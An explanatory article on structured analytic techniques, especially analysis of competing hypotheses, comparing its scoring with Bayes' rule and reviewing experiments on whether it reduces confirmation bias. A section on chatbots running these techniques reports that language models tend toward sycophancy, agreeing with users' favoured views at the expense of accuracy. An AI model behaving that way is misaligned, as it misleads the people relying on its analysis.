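# Can AI Systems Run Structured Analytic Techniques That Counter User Bias?

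## User bias and the techniques meant to counter it

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are written, step-by-step procedures for analyzing a question, meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. Former intelligence officers devised most of them for analysts who had to make judgments from limited, ambiguous and sometimes falsified information, but anyone can now have a chatbot attempt one.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop sees orders fall by a fifth in February. She is fairly sure, at about 80 percent, that a rival's price cut is the cause. Before cutting her own prices, she asks a chatbot to "test" the idea. It returns a table that rates eight pieces of evidence against each of three possible causes (the rival's prices, a fault on her checkout page, and the usual lull after the holidays), with a verdict underneath.

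Whether the test worked depends on what she wanted from it. She may have wanted the procedure followed, in which case anyone can read the conversation and check that the table included real alternatives and that every piece of evidence was rated against each of them. Finding out whether her mind changed requires comparing her 80 percent with the number she would give afterwards. Judging her accuracy requires knowing why orders fell, which the conversation can't establish. Suppose she drops from 80 percent to 50. She has moved toward the truth if the checkout page was broken, but if the rival's price cut was to blame, a faultless procedure has made her less accurate, and she may feel more open-minded for it. She might also stay at 80 percent and be right to. Even then, one case proves little, because someone who is 80 percent sure should be wrong one time in five, so accuracy can only be judged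 over many cases.

User bias is a systematic error in how the person using a tool seeks, weighs or combines evidence. It differs from holding a wrong belief. The shop owner could identify the true cause through biased reasoning, or she could reason carefully and still get it wrong because nobody kept the payment logs.

### The biases

SATs most often target confirmation bias, which means seeking, or giving extra weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. The term covers several errors that happen at different moments.

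One error is in the search for evidence, as when the shop owner looks up her rival's price history and never opens the payment log. Another is in weighting, when someone has both kinds of evidence but holds them to different standards of proof. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, borrows an example from the psychologist Lee Ross. Someone convinced that fatness makes people jolly counts each jolly fat man as support for the theory, but when he meets a gloomy one, he wonders whether the man has a cold or has had a bad day.

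The last is a failure to revise a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heuer asks the reader to imagine that a clandestine source, whose reports have shaped an analyst's views for some time, turns out to be under hostile control. The analyst can keep those views by deciding that the reports were true anyway, or by doubting the report that exposed the source. Heuer speculates that people build a causal story to explain evidence when they receive it, and that the story still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited. He doubts that the tendency to interpret new information in light of old impressions fully explains this failure, which some psychologists treat as a separate bias.

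Correcting one of these errors can leave the others uncorrected. A chatbot that looks for contrary evidence may correct the bias in the owner's search, but this may achieve nothing if she then explains away whatever it finds.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. For example, an analyst who inherits a predecessor's estimate of a country's missile production will usually adjust it in the right direction but not far enough. An order effect is a difference in someone's conclusion caused only by the order in which they see the evidence. The shop owner may blame prices if she reads an angry email about them before she reads the error log, but blame the checkout page if she reads the log first.

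Base-rate neglect means judging a case on its own evidence while ignoring how common each explanation is in general. In Heuer's example, a fighter plane attacks an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight during the Vietnam War. The pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian, and tests have shown that he identifies such planes correctly 80 percent of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85 percent are Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian. The probability that the attacker was Cambodian is about 41 percent, but most people put it at 80 percent. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so only 12 of his 29 "Cambodian" reports would be true. Heuer suggests that people ignore the 85 percent because the make-up of the local air forces did not cause this attack and so seems irrelevant.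 For the shop owner, the equivalent base rate is how often orders fell by a fifth in past Februaries without any action by a rival.

### The techniques

According to Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the introduction to Heuer's book, one of its main points is that knowing about a bias does little, by itself, to help an analyst cope with uncertainty. Telling the shop owner to keep an open mind is therefore unlikely to be enough. A written procedure gives her something to do instead, such as writing down two other causes before she is allowed to rate any of them. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of such procedures, is based on the same premise and lists "the inherent limitations of the human mind" among the perennial problems of intelligence.

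SATs have a second purpose, which concerns the reader more than the analyst. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, notes that a written-out technique lets colleagues and customers see how the analyst reached a judgment and try other assumptions. This could help them even when the technique doesn't improve the judgment.

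An official US guide that Artner and colleagues cite sorts the techniques into three categories. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments more transparent, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and alternative scenarios. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual for staff whose job is to challenge their own side's plans, uses the same three categories. Its imaginative techniques include brainstorming and "alternative futures" analysis, in which a group works out several ways a situation might develop.

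Four techniques recur in discussions of bias:

- A key assumptions check (diagnostic) lists the assumptions on which a judgment rests and questions each of them. The shop owner would have to write down that her customers compare prices before they buy, and then ask how she knows.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH (also diagnostic), rates every item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
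- Devil's advocacy (contrarian) assigns a person to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not that person believes the objection.
- A premortem, which the Army handbook credits to the psychologist Gary Klein and files outside the three families, asks a group to presuppose that its plan has failed and then to explain how.

The techniques address different errors. ACH mainly corrects lopsided weighting, because it requires rating the email about prices under both the favored hypothesis and the hypothesis that the checkout page is broken. Devil's advocacy can correct the search for evidence if the advocate finds new evidence. None of the techniques, as briefly described above, would prompt anyone to ask for a base rate.

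### How the techniques spread

Devil's advocacy is the oldest of the four techniques. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, traces it to Pope Sixtus V, who created the office of devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century to make the case against each candidate for sainthood. American intelligence tried to copy it after failing to foresee the 1973 war. William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, wanted to build "an automatic challenge" to consensus into the analytical process, and his staff spent most of a year on a proposal.

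The managers they interviewed were largely against it. Some argued that a person playing a role drifts toward extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows it is a role. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with an objection that the people raising it had no reason to think correct. The November 1974 proposal conceded that the versions managers would accept were generally those least likely to have any real effect, and the agencies never adopted a formal mechanism. Marchio credits the attempt with contributing to later ones, including the Red Cell, a contrarian analysis unit that the CIA set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

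Heuer worked on the CIA's operational side for 24 years before moving to its analytical directorate in 1975. The long dispute over whether the Soviet defector Yuriy Nosenko was genuine had revived his student interest in how anyone knows what is true. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of papers for CIA analysts that turned findings from cognitive psychology into advice, and the agency published them as a book in 1999. Its best-known chapter presents ACH as an eight-step procedure. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) dates SATs as a body of methods to these writings.

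Two intelligence failures, over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, turned a specialist's advice into policy. On Iraq, the official commission of inquiry, which RAND quotes in a separate report on intelligence analysis, found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". This closely matches the textbook description of confirmation bias, although the quality of the sources was also at issue.

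Congress had by then passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Section 1017 required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, where appropriate. Section 1019 set up regular reviews of finished reports to check, for instance, whether they expressed uncertainty properly and distinguished the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions. Neither section names a particular technique.

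Fingar (2024), in *From Mandate to Results*, recalls that the agencies found the law "unwanted and unloved". He was responsible for carrying out its provisions on analysis, and he regards most of the required standards as a repackaging of what good analysts already did. Training changed more visibly. His office created Analysis 101, a joint course for new analysts from all the agencies, and the National Research Council cites the course's syllabus as an example of SATs in introductory teaching. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) made the basic techniques the core of its own foundation courses, with its *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as the reference. Congress has kept returning to the subject. In December 2025 it amended a 2022 provision (in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* subchapter) that requires a policy on training in analytic standards.

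All this effort went into the first of the shop owner's three outcomes. The reviews under section 1019 cover how analysts made a report but not whether its judgments came true. Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' own evaluation programs did not try to assess accuracy either, and that no agency routinely measured how SATs affected the quality of its analysis. This is understandable, because many intelligence questions never get a clear answer, but it means that wide adoption is weak evidence that the techniques work.

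SATs also spread steadily through the intelligence services of several other NATO members after 2001, but without agreement on how to teach or apply them, according to *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (Borg and Gustafson, 2025). American courses treat the techniques as separate tools to use as needed, while European courses tend to teach them as part of a broader method drawn from social science. Borg and Gustafson argue that research that overlooks these differences distorts how effective SATs appear. The same caution applies to software, because an instruction to "run ACH" doesn't specify which version of ACH to use or how much of the surrounding method to include.

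### Why a language model might seem suited to the work

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions, including instructions to work through a technique step by step.

Using AI to run SATs is attractive partly because it saves time. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed objected to the time SATs take, especially for reports on a short deadline. A model can fill in a matrix of eight items and three hypotheses in well under a minute, and can redo the ratings repeatedly if the user thinks of a fourth hypothesis. It can also argue any side on request, without the reluctance a junior analyst may feel about telling a superior they are wrong. However, the managers' complaint from 1974 still applies. The shop owner knows the chatbot is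 raising objections because she told it to, so she can discount them.

A harder problem is that Heuer designed his procedures to change the thinking of the analyst who carries them out. When a chatbot fills in the table, the owner may skip the ratings and read only the verdict, in which case she hasn't followed the procedure that was supposed to correct her bias. She also told the chatbot in her request which answer she favored, and language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or supporting their views at the expense of accuracy.

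## How analysis of competing hypotheses scores evidence, compared with Bayes' rule

ACH combines a method for filling in a table with a rule for choosing the winning hypothesis from it. Most of the criticism concerns the rule.

### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure as a way to counter a habit he calls satisficing. An analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, checks whether the evidence supports it and, if it does, stops looking. Much of that evidence may fit the other answers equally well, but the analyst misses this by testing one answer at a time.

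In step 1 the analyst lists possible answers to the question, ideally with colleagues from different backgrounds. This counters the habit of settling on the first plausible idea. The analyst may strike out a hypothesis if there is positive evidence against it, but not merely because nothing supports it yet. Heuer's example is deception by an opponent. A competent deceiver leaves few traces, so a lack of traces is no reason to drop the hypothesis.

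In step 2, the analyst lists evidence and arguments. For each hypothesis, she asks what she should expect to see, and not see, if it were true. She also lists her own assumptions and things that are missing, such as preparations an army has not made for an attack. This step is meant to counter one-sided search. If the shop owner's checkout page were broken, she would expect to find failed payments, which gives her a reason to open the payment log.

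In step 3, the analyst builds a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She works along the rows, rating each item against every hypothesis before moving to the next. This gives her a sense of which items are diagnostic, meaning that they separate the hypotheses. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has. Heuer thinks this step may be the most important, and it is the one that counters lopsided weighting.

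In step 4, the analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses and moves evidence with no diagnostic value from the matrix to a separate list. This removes evidence that seemed to support the favored hypothesis only because it was consistent with every hypothesis.

In step 5, the analyst reads down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis, which yields a tentative ranking. People naturally give more weight to supporting evidence than to contradicting evidence, and Heuer wants them to do the opposite. He writes that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is "probably the most likely one" and that the pluses are "far less significant".

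In step 6, the analyst asks what would follow if the few items of evidence that largely determine the ranking were wrong, misread or planted. This produces a short list of things to recheck. It counters reliance on unexamined assumptions, and it should also make it harder to keep a belief after its source is discredited, because the analyst has already written down which conclusion depended on which source.

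In step 7, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explains why she rejected the less likely ones, so that neither she nor her reader treats the most likely one as certain. In step 8, the final step, she names future events that would change her mind, which makes those events harder to explain away if they happen.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, identify five measures against confirmation bias in this procedure: listing alternative hypotheses, rating the evidence, emphasizing diagnostic items, choosing a hypothesis by inconsistent evidence alone, and setting out indicators for the future. Only the fourth requires the analyst to ignore something she knows.

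### The inconsistency score

Heuer let analysts choose their own notation and used pluses and minuses in his example. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe a numerical version. Each cell holds a rating from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column to get that hypothesis's inconsistency score, and the hypothesis with the score closest to zero ranks first.

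With ratings invented for the purpose, part of the shop owner's matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Rival's prices | Checkout fault | Post-holiday lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's angry email about prices | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| More failed payments in the log | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Visits to the shop held steady | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Orders also dipped last February | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **0** | **−3** |

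The checkout fault ranks first because no evidence counts against it. Two of the four rows, the email and last year's dip, had no influence on that result because neither contains a negative number. Yet the email is the best evidence for the rival's prices, and last year's dip is the best evidence for a lull.

Because only "inconsistent" ratings count toward the score, much of an ordinary matrix has no effect on it. In *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004) had 25 students at the Naval Postgraduate School work through two intelligence cases, some on paper and some with software. On average, only about a quarter of the cells in their finished matrices were rated "inconsistent". The other three-quarters were consistent or neutral.

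Mandel and colleagues show the consequences with an example that has two hypotheses and five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. The last item is inconsistent with both, giving A an inconsistency score of −2 and B a score of −1. The procedure therefore ranks B first, even though the other four items fit A very well and give B little or no support.

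### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

The standard way to weigh evidence between hypotheses starts from a different quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the approach that epistemologists and logicians have studied most in recent years judges a hypothesis by how likely it makes the evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to combine the results. For two hypotheses, the theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

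odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for hypotheses A and B and evidence E:

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E|A) / P(E|B)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio of 3 means that the evidence is three times as probable under A, and a ratio of 1 means that it doesn't help you choose between A and B. The ratios of several items of evidence can be multiplied if the items are independent, meaning that once you know which hypothesis is true, learning one item doesn't change the probability of another.

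Ratings of 2 and 0 don't correspond to any particular ratio, so comparing ACH with Bayes' rule on the five-item example requires an assumption. Suppose each of the first four items favors A by 3 to 1 and the fifth favors B by 3 to 1. The combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ⅓, or 27. If A and B were equally probable at the start, and one of them must be true, the odds are now 27 to 1 for A, a probability of about 96 percent, whereas ACH favors B.

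The first four items together favor A by 81 to 1, so B would come out ahead if the fifth item favored it by more than that. Sometimes one item is that damaging. But the analyst recorded the fifth item as −2 for A and −1 for B, the smallest difference the scale allows, and the result under the scoring rule would be the same whether the item was worth 3 to 1 or 3,000 to 1.

Heuer's collaborators tried to bring the two methods closer together. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes a program they built with him at the Palo Alto Research Center that scores hypotheses in two ways. One is the inconsistency count, with an extra setting that doubles the penalty for high-weight evidence and halves it for low-weight evidence. The other multiplies, as Bayes' rule does. At medium weight, an "inconsistent" rating multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85 and a "very inconsistent" one by about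 0.72. The program then rescales the scores to sum to 1.

In the five-item example, the multiplying version gives B about 54 percent and A about 46. This is less emphatic than a simple win for B, but still far from 96 percent for A, because this version also ignores every positive rating. Good and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a true Bayesian model" and warn against reading the percentages as detailed probabilities.

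### What goes wrong in the scoring

Discarding supporting evidence does the most obvious damage, but it interacts with the lack of any definition of "consistent". An analyst might take the word to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, or the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, add a third reading, an intuitive sense of how well the two match. These readings can give very different answers. For example, a fever is highly probable if a patient has malaria, but in most countries malaria is a very improbable explanation of a fever.

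Even two analysts who agree on the meaning can get opposite results if one is stricter. Suppose a second analyst sees the same differences between A and B in the five-item example but rates both hypotheses two points lower on each of the first four items. A now has {0, 0, 0, 0, −2} and B has {−2, −2, −1, −2, −1}, so A wins with a score of −2 against B's −8. The result changes because the inconsistency score depends on where each analyst puts zero. The same uniform change would make no difference under Bayes' rule, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how the hypotheses compare.

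Vague ratings also cause errors in step 4. The National Research Council points out that a government might recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert either because it intends hostilities or because it hopes to prevent them. An analyst would probably mark a recall as consistent with both hypotheses and then delete it as undiagnostic. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* encourages this in a passage that Mandel and colleagues quote, which says analysts can judge evidence unimportant if it could support more than one hypothesis. But if governments planning a war recall their diplomats three times as often as governments trying to avoid one, the analyst has deleted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

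The matrix used in analysis of competing hypotheses leaves out base rates. In Heuer's example, a pilot over Vietnam reports that his attacker was Cambodian. A matrix with that report as its only row would favor the Cambodian hypothesis, because the report is inconsistent with a Vietnamese plane. Bayes' rule starts from the base-rate odds of 15 to 85 that the plane was Cambodian and multiplies them by the report's likelihood ratio of 4 (an 80 percent chance of the report if the plane was Cambodian, against 20 percent if it was Vietnamese). The resulting odds are 60 to 85, a 41 percent probability that the plane was Cambodian, which most people miss.

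An analyst could add "85 percent of the fighters here are Vietnamese" as a row, since step 2 allows for background assumptions. But the procedure doesn't prompt her to, and a rating of −1 or −2 would only crudely represent odds of almost 6 to 1. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH will give different results from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses are much more probable than others at the outset. In the shop owner's case, a lull that comes every February may well be much more probable than a broken checkout page.

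Dependent evidence causes the opposite error, in which one fact counts several times. Suppose two reports each favor a hypothesis by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favor it by 9 to 1. If the second only repeats what the first source said, the total should stay at 3 to 1. An analyst who treats the copy as fresh evidence ends up with odds three times as high as they should be. Bayes' rule shows how to avoid this mistake, though it doesn't prevent it. The analyst has to calculate the second report's likelihood ratio with the first report already taken as known, which makes that ratio 1.

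In ACH, entering the same report twice doubles the points it counts against a hypothesis it contradicts. Repeating a report that only supports a hypothesis has no effect, because ACH doesn't count support. Good and colleagues warn users that entering dependent items can make the program's guidance misleading. The warning seems necessary, since Karvetski and Mandel say that ACH gives no guidance on dependent evidence or on how to divide evidence into items. They cite an earlier experiment in which users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate, and did so more when the overlap was made more obvious. They also recall the informant code-named Curveball, whose fabricated claims were behind significant evidence for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an analyst gives each report from such a source its own row, a single fabrication can appear to have independent support.

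ACH also has no step that makes the final probabilities sum to 1. Step 7 calls for the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, but the procedure has no rule for converting inconsistency scores into probabilities. Given scores of −2, 0 and −3, the shop owner might assign 40 percent to the rival's prices, 60 to the checkout fault and 30 to the lull. These add up to 130 percent, which is impossible if only one of them can be the main cause. Karvetski and Mandel think ACH is unlikely to help with such errors, because people tend to raise the probability of every hypothesis when the evidence seems to fit them all. A full Bayesian calculation prevents the error by dividing each hypothesis's share by the total, and coherentization can correct the probabilities afterwards. The rescaling in the 2004 program also corrects them, provided that the list of hypotheses is complete.

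### The argument from falsification

Heuer deliberately left supporting evidence out of the score. He argues that no amount of consistent information can prove a hypothesis, because the same information may also be consistent with another one, while a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. He takes this from the scientific method, which he describes as eliminating hypotheses and tentatively accepting those that survive.

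The idea is closely associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, whose argument rests on a logical asymmetry. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next might be black, but one black swan refutes the claim. Randolph Pherson, who later wrote a handbook of SATs with Heuer, has described ACH as an application of Popper's philosophy of science to intelligence.

Mandel and colleagues reply that the asymmetry holds for universal claims, which intelligence analysts seldom assess. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", for example, is a claim about one country at one time. A report that a particular laboratory is empty counts against the claim, but the work may have moved elsewhere, or the report may be wrong. Few such hypotheses could be refuted by a single item of evidence.

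Some particular claims are instead easier to prove than to disprove. One sighting proves that there is a black swan on the lake, but no number of visits without a sighting quite disproves it. The shop owner's hypothesis about her checkout page is similar. If the page crashes when she tries to buy something, she has found a fault, though she still has to show that it explains the lost orders. If the page works, there may still be a fault that affects only some customers.

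Niemoczynski (2025) raises a more philosophical objection in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He accepts that refutation is a sound form of argument but denies that surviving it makes a hypothesis likely. For Popper, a theory that passes a test has only avoided refutation so far. ACH goes further and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most probable. But there may be little evidence against that hypothesis because nobody looked in the right place, or because someone hid it.

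Niemoczynski's point about survival is right, but his main illustration is less fair to Heuer. He imagines analysts who find no sign of Indian nuclear testing and wrongly conclude that there is none. Heuer uses almost the same case, India's surprise tests of 1998, to recommend ACH. Heuer says that an analyst tempted to write "there is no evidence that ..." should first ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. In Bayesian terms, if India could hide its preparations nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio between a planned test and no test is 0.9 to 1, so seeing nothing is only weak evidence against a planned test. An analyst who follows Heuer's text would catch this, but one who only adds up minuses might not.

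Niemoczynski proposes a matrix that rates how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. In a worked version of the India case, he gives concealed testing 20 points, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11, while ACH ranks earthquakes first. He made up the case, so it can't show which method is more accurate, and two of his hypotheses overlap, since earthquakes can occur in a country that is not testing. His method counts supporting evidence, but it would still count a repeated report twice, and it has no separate step for base rates.

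The argument for disconfirmation is right only in that some contradictory evidence is very strong. An item that is 1,000 times as probable under hypothesis B as under A outweighs six independent items that each favor A by 3 to 1, because those six combine to only 729 to 1. But this strength comes from the size of the ratio, which can be just as large for supporting evidence. ACH scoring also greatly underweights such strong contradictory evidence. In the multiplying version of the 2004 program, the strongest entry against a hypothesis, "very inconsistent" with high weight, reduces its score only to about 52 percent of its previous value.

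### What the matrix does well

The rule against counting support does prevent a real error. Suppose the shop owner has six items of evidence that fit both the rival's price cut and a seasonal lull equally well. She may feel that the case for the price cut is strong, but each item has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even together they don't help her determine which of the two is to blame. ACH correctly ignores them. But it wrongly treats a row rated 2 and 0 the same way as a row rated 2 and 2, even though only the first shows a difference between the hypotheses.

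Working across the rows in step 3 can bring out that difference. An analyst who asks how well one item fits each hypothesis is close to asking for a likelihood ratio, and a refinement from Heuer brings her much closer. Instead of a plus or minus, she can write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row then gives the likelihood ratio for those two hypotheses. The standard scoring doesn't use these probabilities, but the table can hold them without being redesigned.

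Heuer also never meant the tally to be final. He calls it "only a rough ranking", because some items matter more than others and a minus can't show how serious a contradiction is. If the analyst disagrees with the matrix, he tells her to work out what it leaves out and add it. So the example in which A loses to B is a fair criticism of the scoring rule and of any software that applies it automatically. A thoughtful analyst who followed the chapter would notice that something was wrong, but she would then be relying on the intuition that the procedure was supposed to discipline. Only experiments can show whether people judge better with ACH than without it.

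Good and colleagues defend the simple scoring on practical grounds. Sound probabilistic methods need many conditional probabilities, which analysts seldom have, and people tend to drop methods that are too much trouble. The National Research Council is less sympathetic, noting that students of business and public health routinely learn probability theory, and that analysts have occasionally used Bayes' rule on real problems, including the Cuban missile crisis and the risk of war in the Middle East.

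Bayes' rule takes little extra work for a question as small as the shop owner's. She might guess, from past slumps, that a rival's prices are twice as likely a cause as a checkout fault. She might also judge the angry email twice as probable if prices are to blame, and the failed payments nine times and the steady visits twice as probable if the checkout page is broken. Multiplying the base rate by the email's ratio gives 4 to 1 for prices, and multiplying the other two ratios gives 18 to 1 for the fault, so the fault is favored overall by 4.5 to 1. The email and the base rate both count this time, but the evidence for a fault outweighs their support for her theory about prices.

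Those numbers are guesses, and Bayes' rule does not correct biased ones. An owner attached to her theory could decide that failed payments are only slightly more probable with a broken page, and the result would reflect her bias. With either kind of scoring, a written matrix provides an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees with her conclusion can find the row that led to it, point to the 9 and ask how many payments fail in a normal week.

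## What experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses found

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Five years after his book came out, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) could cite only one experiment that had tested it, with mixed results. Some later experiments tested whether ACH makes people less partial to an explanation they already favor. Others tested whether it makes their probability estimates more accurate, which is a separate question because an even-handed person can still combine the evidence badly.

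### Effects on confirmation bias

Cheikes and colleagues worked with the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They asked 24 volunteers, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three possible causes: a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, friction causing a spark, or the gun captain hiding an incendiary device among the bags. The volunteers read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points of confidence among the three causes. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favored ramming and sabotage, while the full set, in their judgment, favored friction.

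Twelve volunteers took a tutorial on ACH and then rated each item in a matrix as they read it. The other twelve only read the evidence and filled in a matrix at the end.

In both groups, people who were more confident in a cause after one round tended to rate the next round's evidence as more favorable to it. This suggests confirmation bias, because someone without it would rate new evidence the same way whichever cause she already favored. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The volunteers' bias lay in giving more weight to evidence that supported their favored cause. They rarely mistook evidence against that cause for evidence in its favor.

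ACH made a clear difference only among the people who had never worked as analysts. Their correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the experienced analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, but this difference could again be due to chance.

Later papers cite the result for novices as evidence that ACH can work, but it is fragile. It compares seven people with five, and the researchers had not planned to split the sample by experience. Their significance test also treated 108 ratings from these 12 people as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The control group rated the evidence only after reading all of it, so the two groups differed in when they gave their ratings as well as in whether they used ACH. The researchers looked for an effect of this delay among the experienced analysts and found none.

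ACH didn't weaken first impressions either. The cause a volunteer favored after the first round still had an average of 47 of the 100 points at the end with ACH and 51 without. ACH did change how volunteers misread items that the researchers considered neutral. Volunteers without ACH usually counted such an item in a cause's favor (61 of 78 misreadings), while those using ACH did so about half the time (53 of 101). ACH reduced this tendency to see neutral items as support, but the tendency had no clear connection with which cause a volunteer preferred, so it was apparently not confirmation bias.

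Two later experiments found no benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel summarize one by Whitesmith (2019), in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami et al., 2024) describes the other, by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), in which 191 law students read a case that pointed to a suspect's guilt and then chose which further evidence to collect. Those trained in ACH made much the same choices as the others, and only about a third of the trained students reported using the matrix.

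One explanation for such results is that there was little bias to correct. Both groups of law students asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. The 2024 paper also reports a test of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who judged two problems designed to show whether they counted only supporting evidence, only contradictory evidence, or both. About 66 percent balanced both kinds, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 percent on contradictory evidence alone. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a technique designed to make them do so can't achieve much.

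The newest trial suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because participants were biased and ACH didn't remove the bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German courts assess whether a witness's statement is credible. Each participant learned that the defense, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them, then read a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Those hired by the defense put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those hired by the alleged victim's side. Half of the participants used ACH, which had no significant effect on which evidence they emphasized or how credible they found the statement.

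The comparison in that trial was demanding because the other half of the participants followed the standard German approach, which has required experts since 1999 to consider alternative hypotheses and try to rule them out. The trial therefore shows that adding a matrix to that approach achieved little, but it didn't compare either approach with unaided judgment.

### Effects on accuracy and coherence

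The MITRE experiment could not measure accuracy because nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion on the Iowa. Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. A captured man belonged to one of four fictional tribes, and the analysts had to judge the probability of each. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe with each characteristic. By Bayes' rule, he was most likely a Conda (46 percent), followed by Dengo (31), Bango (15) and Acanda (8).

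Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. The other half took the course afterwards. In a second paper on the same experiment, Dhami and colleagues checked the analysts' written work to see which steps of ACH they had carried out. The table combines results from both papers.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
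| Average error per probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Identified all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

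The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. The other five are statistically significant, but Dhami and colleagues tested more than a dozen measures, and the difference in identifying all the clues might not remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

The error figures are the average difference between an analyst's probability and the one given by Bayes' rule, so an analyst who gave the Conda 70 percent instead of 46 would have an error of 0.24 on that tribe. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the base rates would have had an average error of about 0.10, less than half that of either group, but would still have picked the wrong tribe. The analysts did worse largely because their probabilities were too high overall, which accounted for about 73 percent of the error in the ACH group and 50 percent in the control group. When Mandel and colleagues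 adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 1, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared.

ACH users therefore seem to have given too much probability to everything. They were no worse at ranking the tribes, though both groups did poorly. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without.

The fourth row shows the best result for ACH. The researchers calculated how much each clue improves the chance of picking the right tribe, and the ACH users' ratings tracked this far better than the control group's. In the control group, analysts who were better at judging the clues also gave more accurate probabilities, but among ACH users there was almost no connection between the two. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and call for replication. They tentatively suggest that analysts learn from the matrix to examine evidence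 one row at a time, but then have only a crude sum for combining it.

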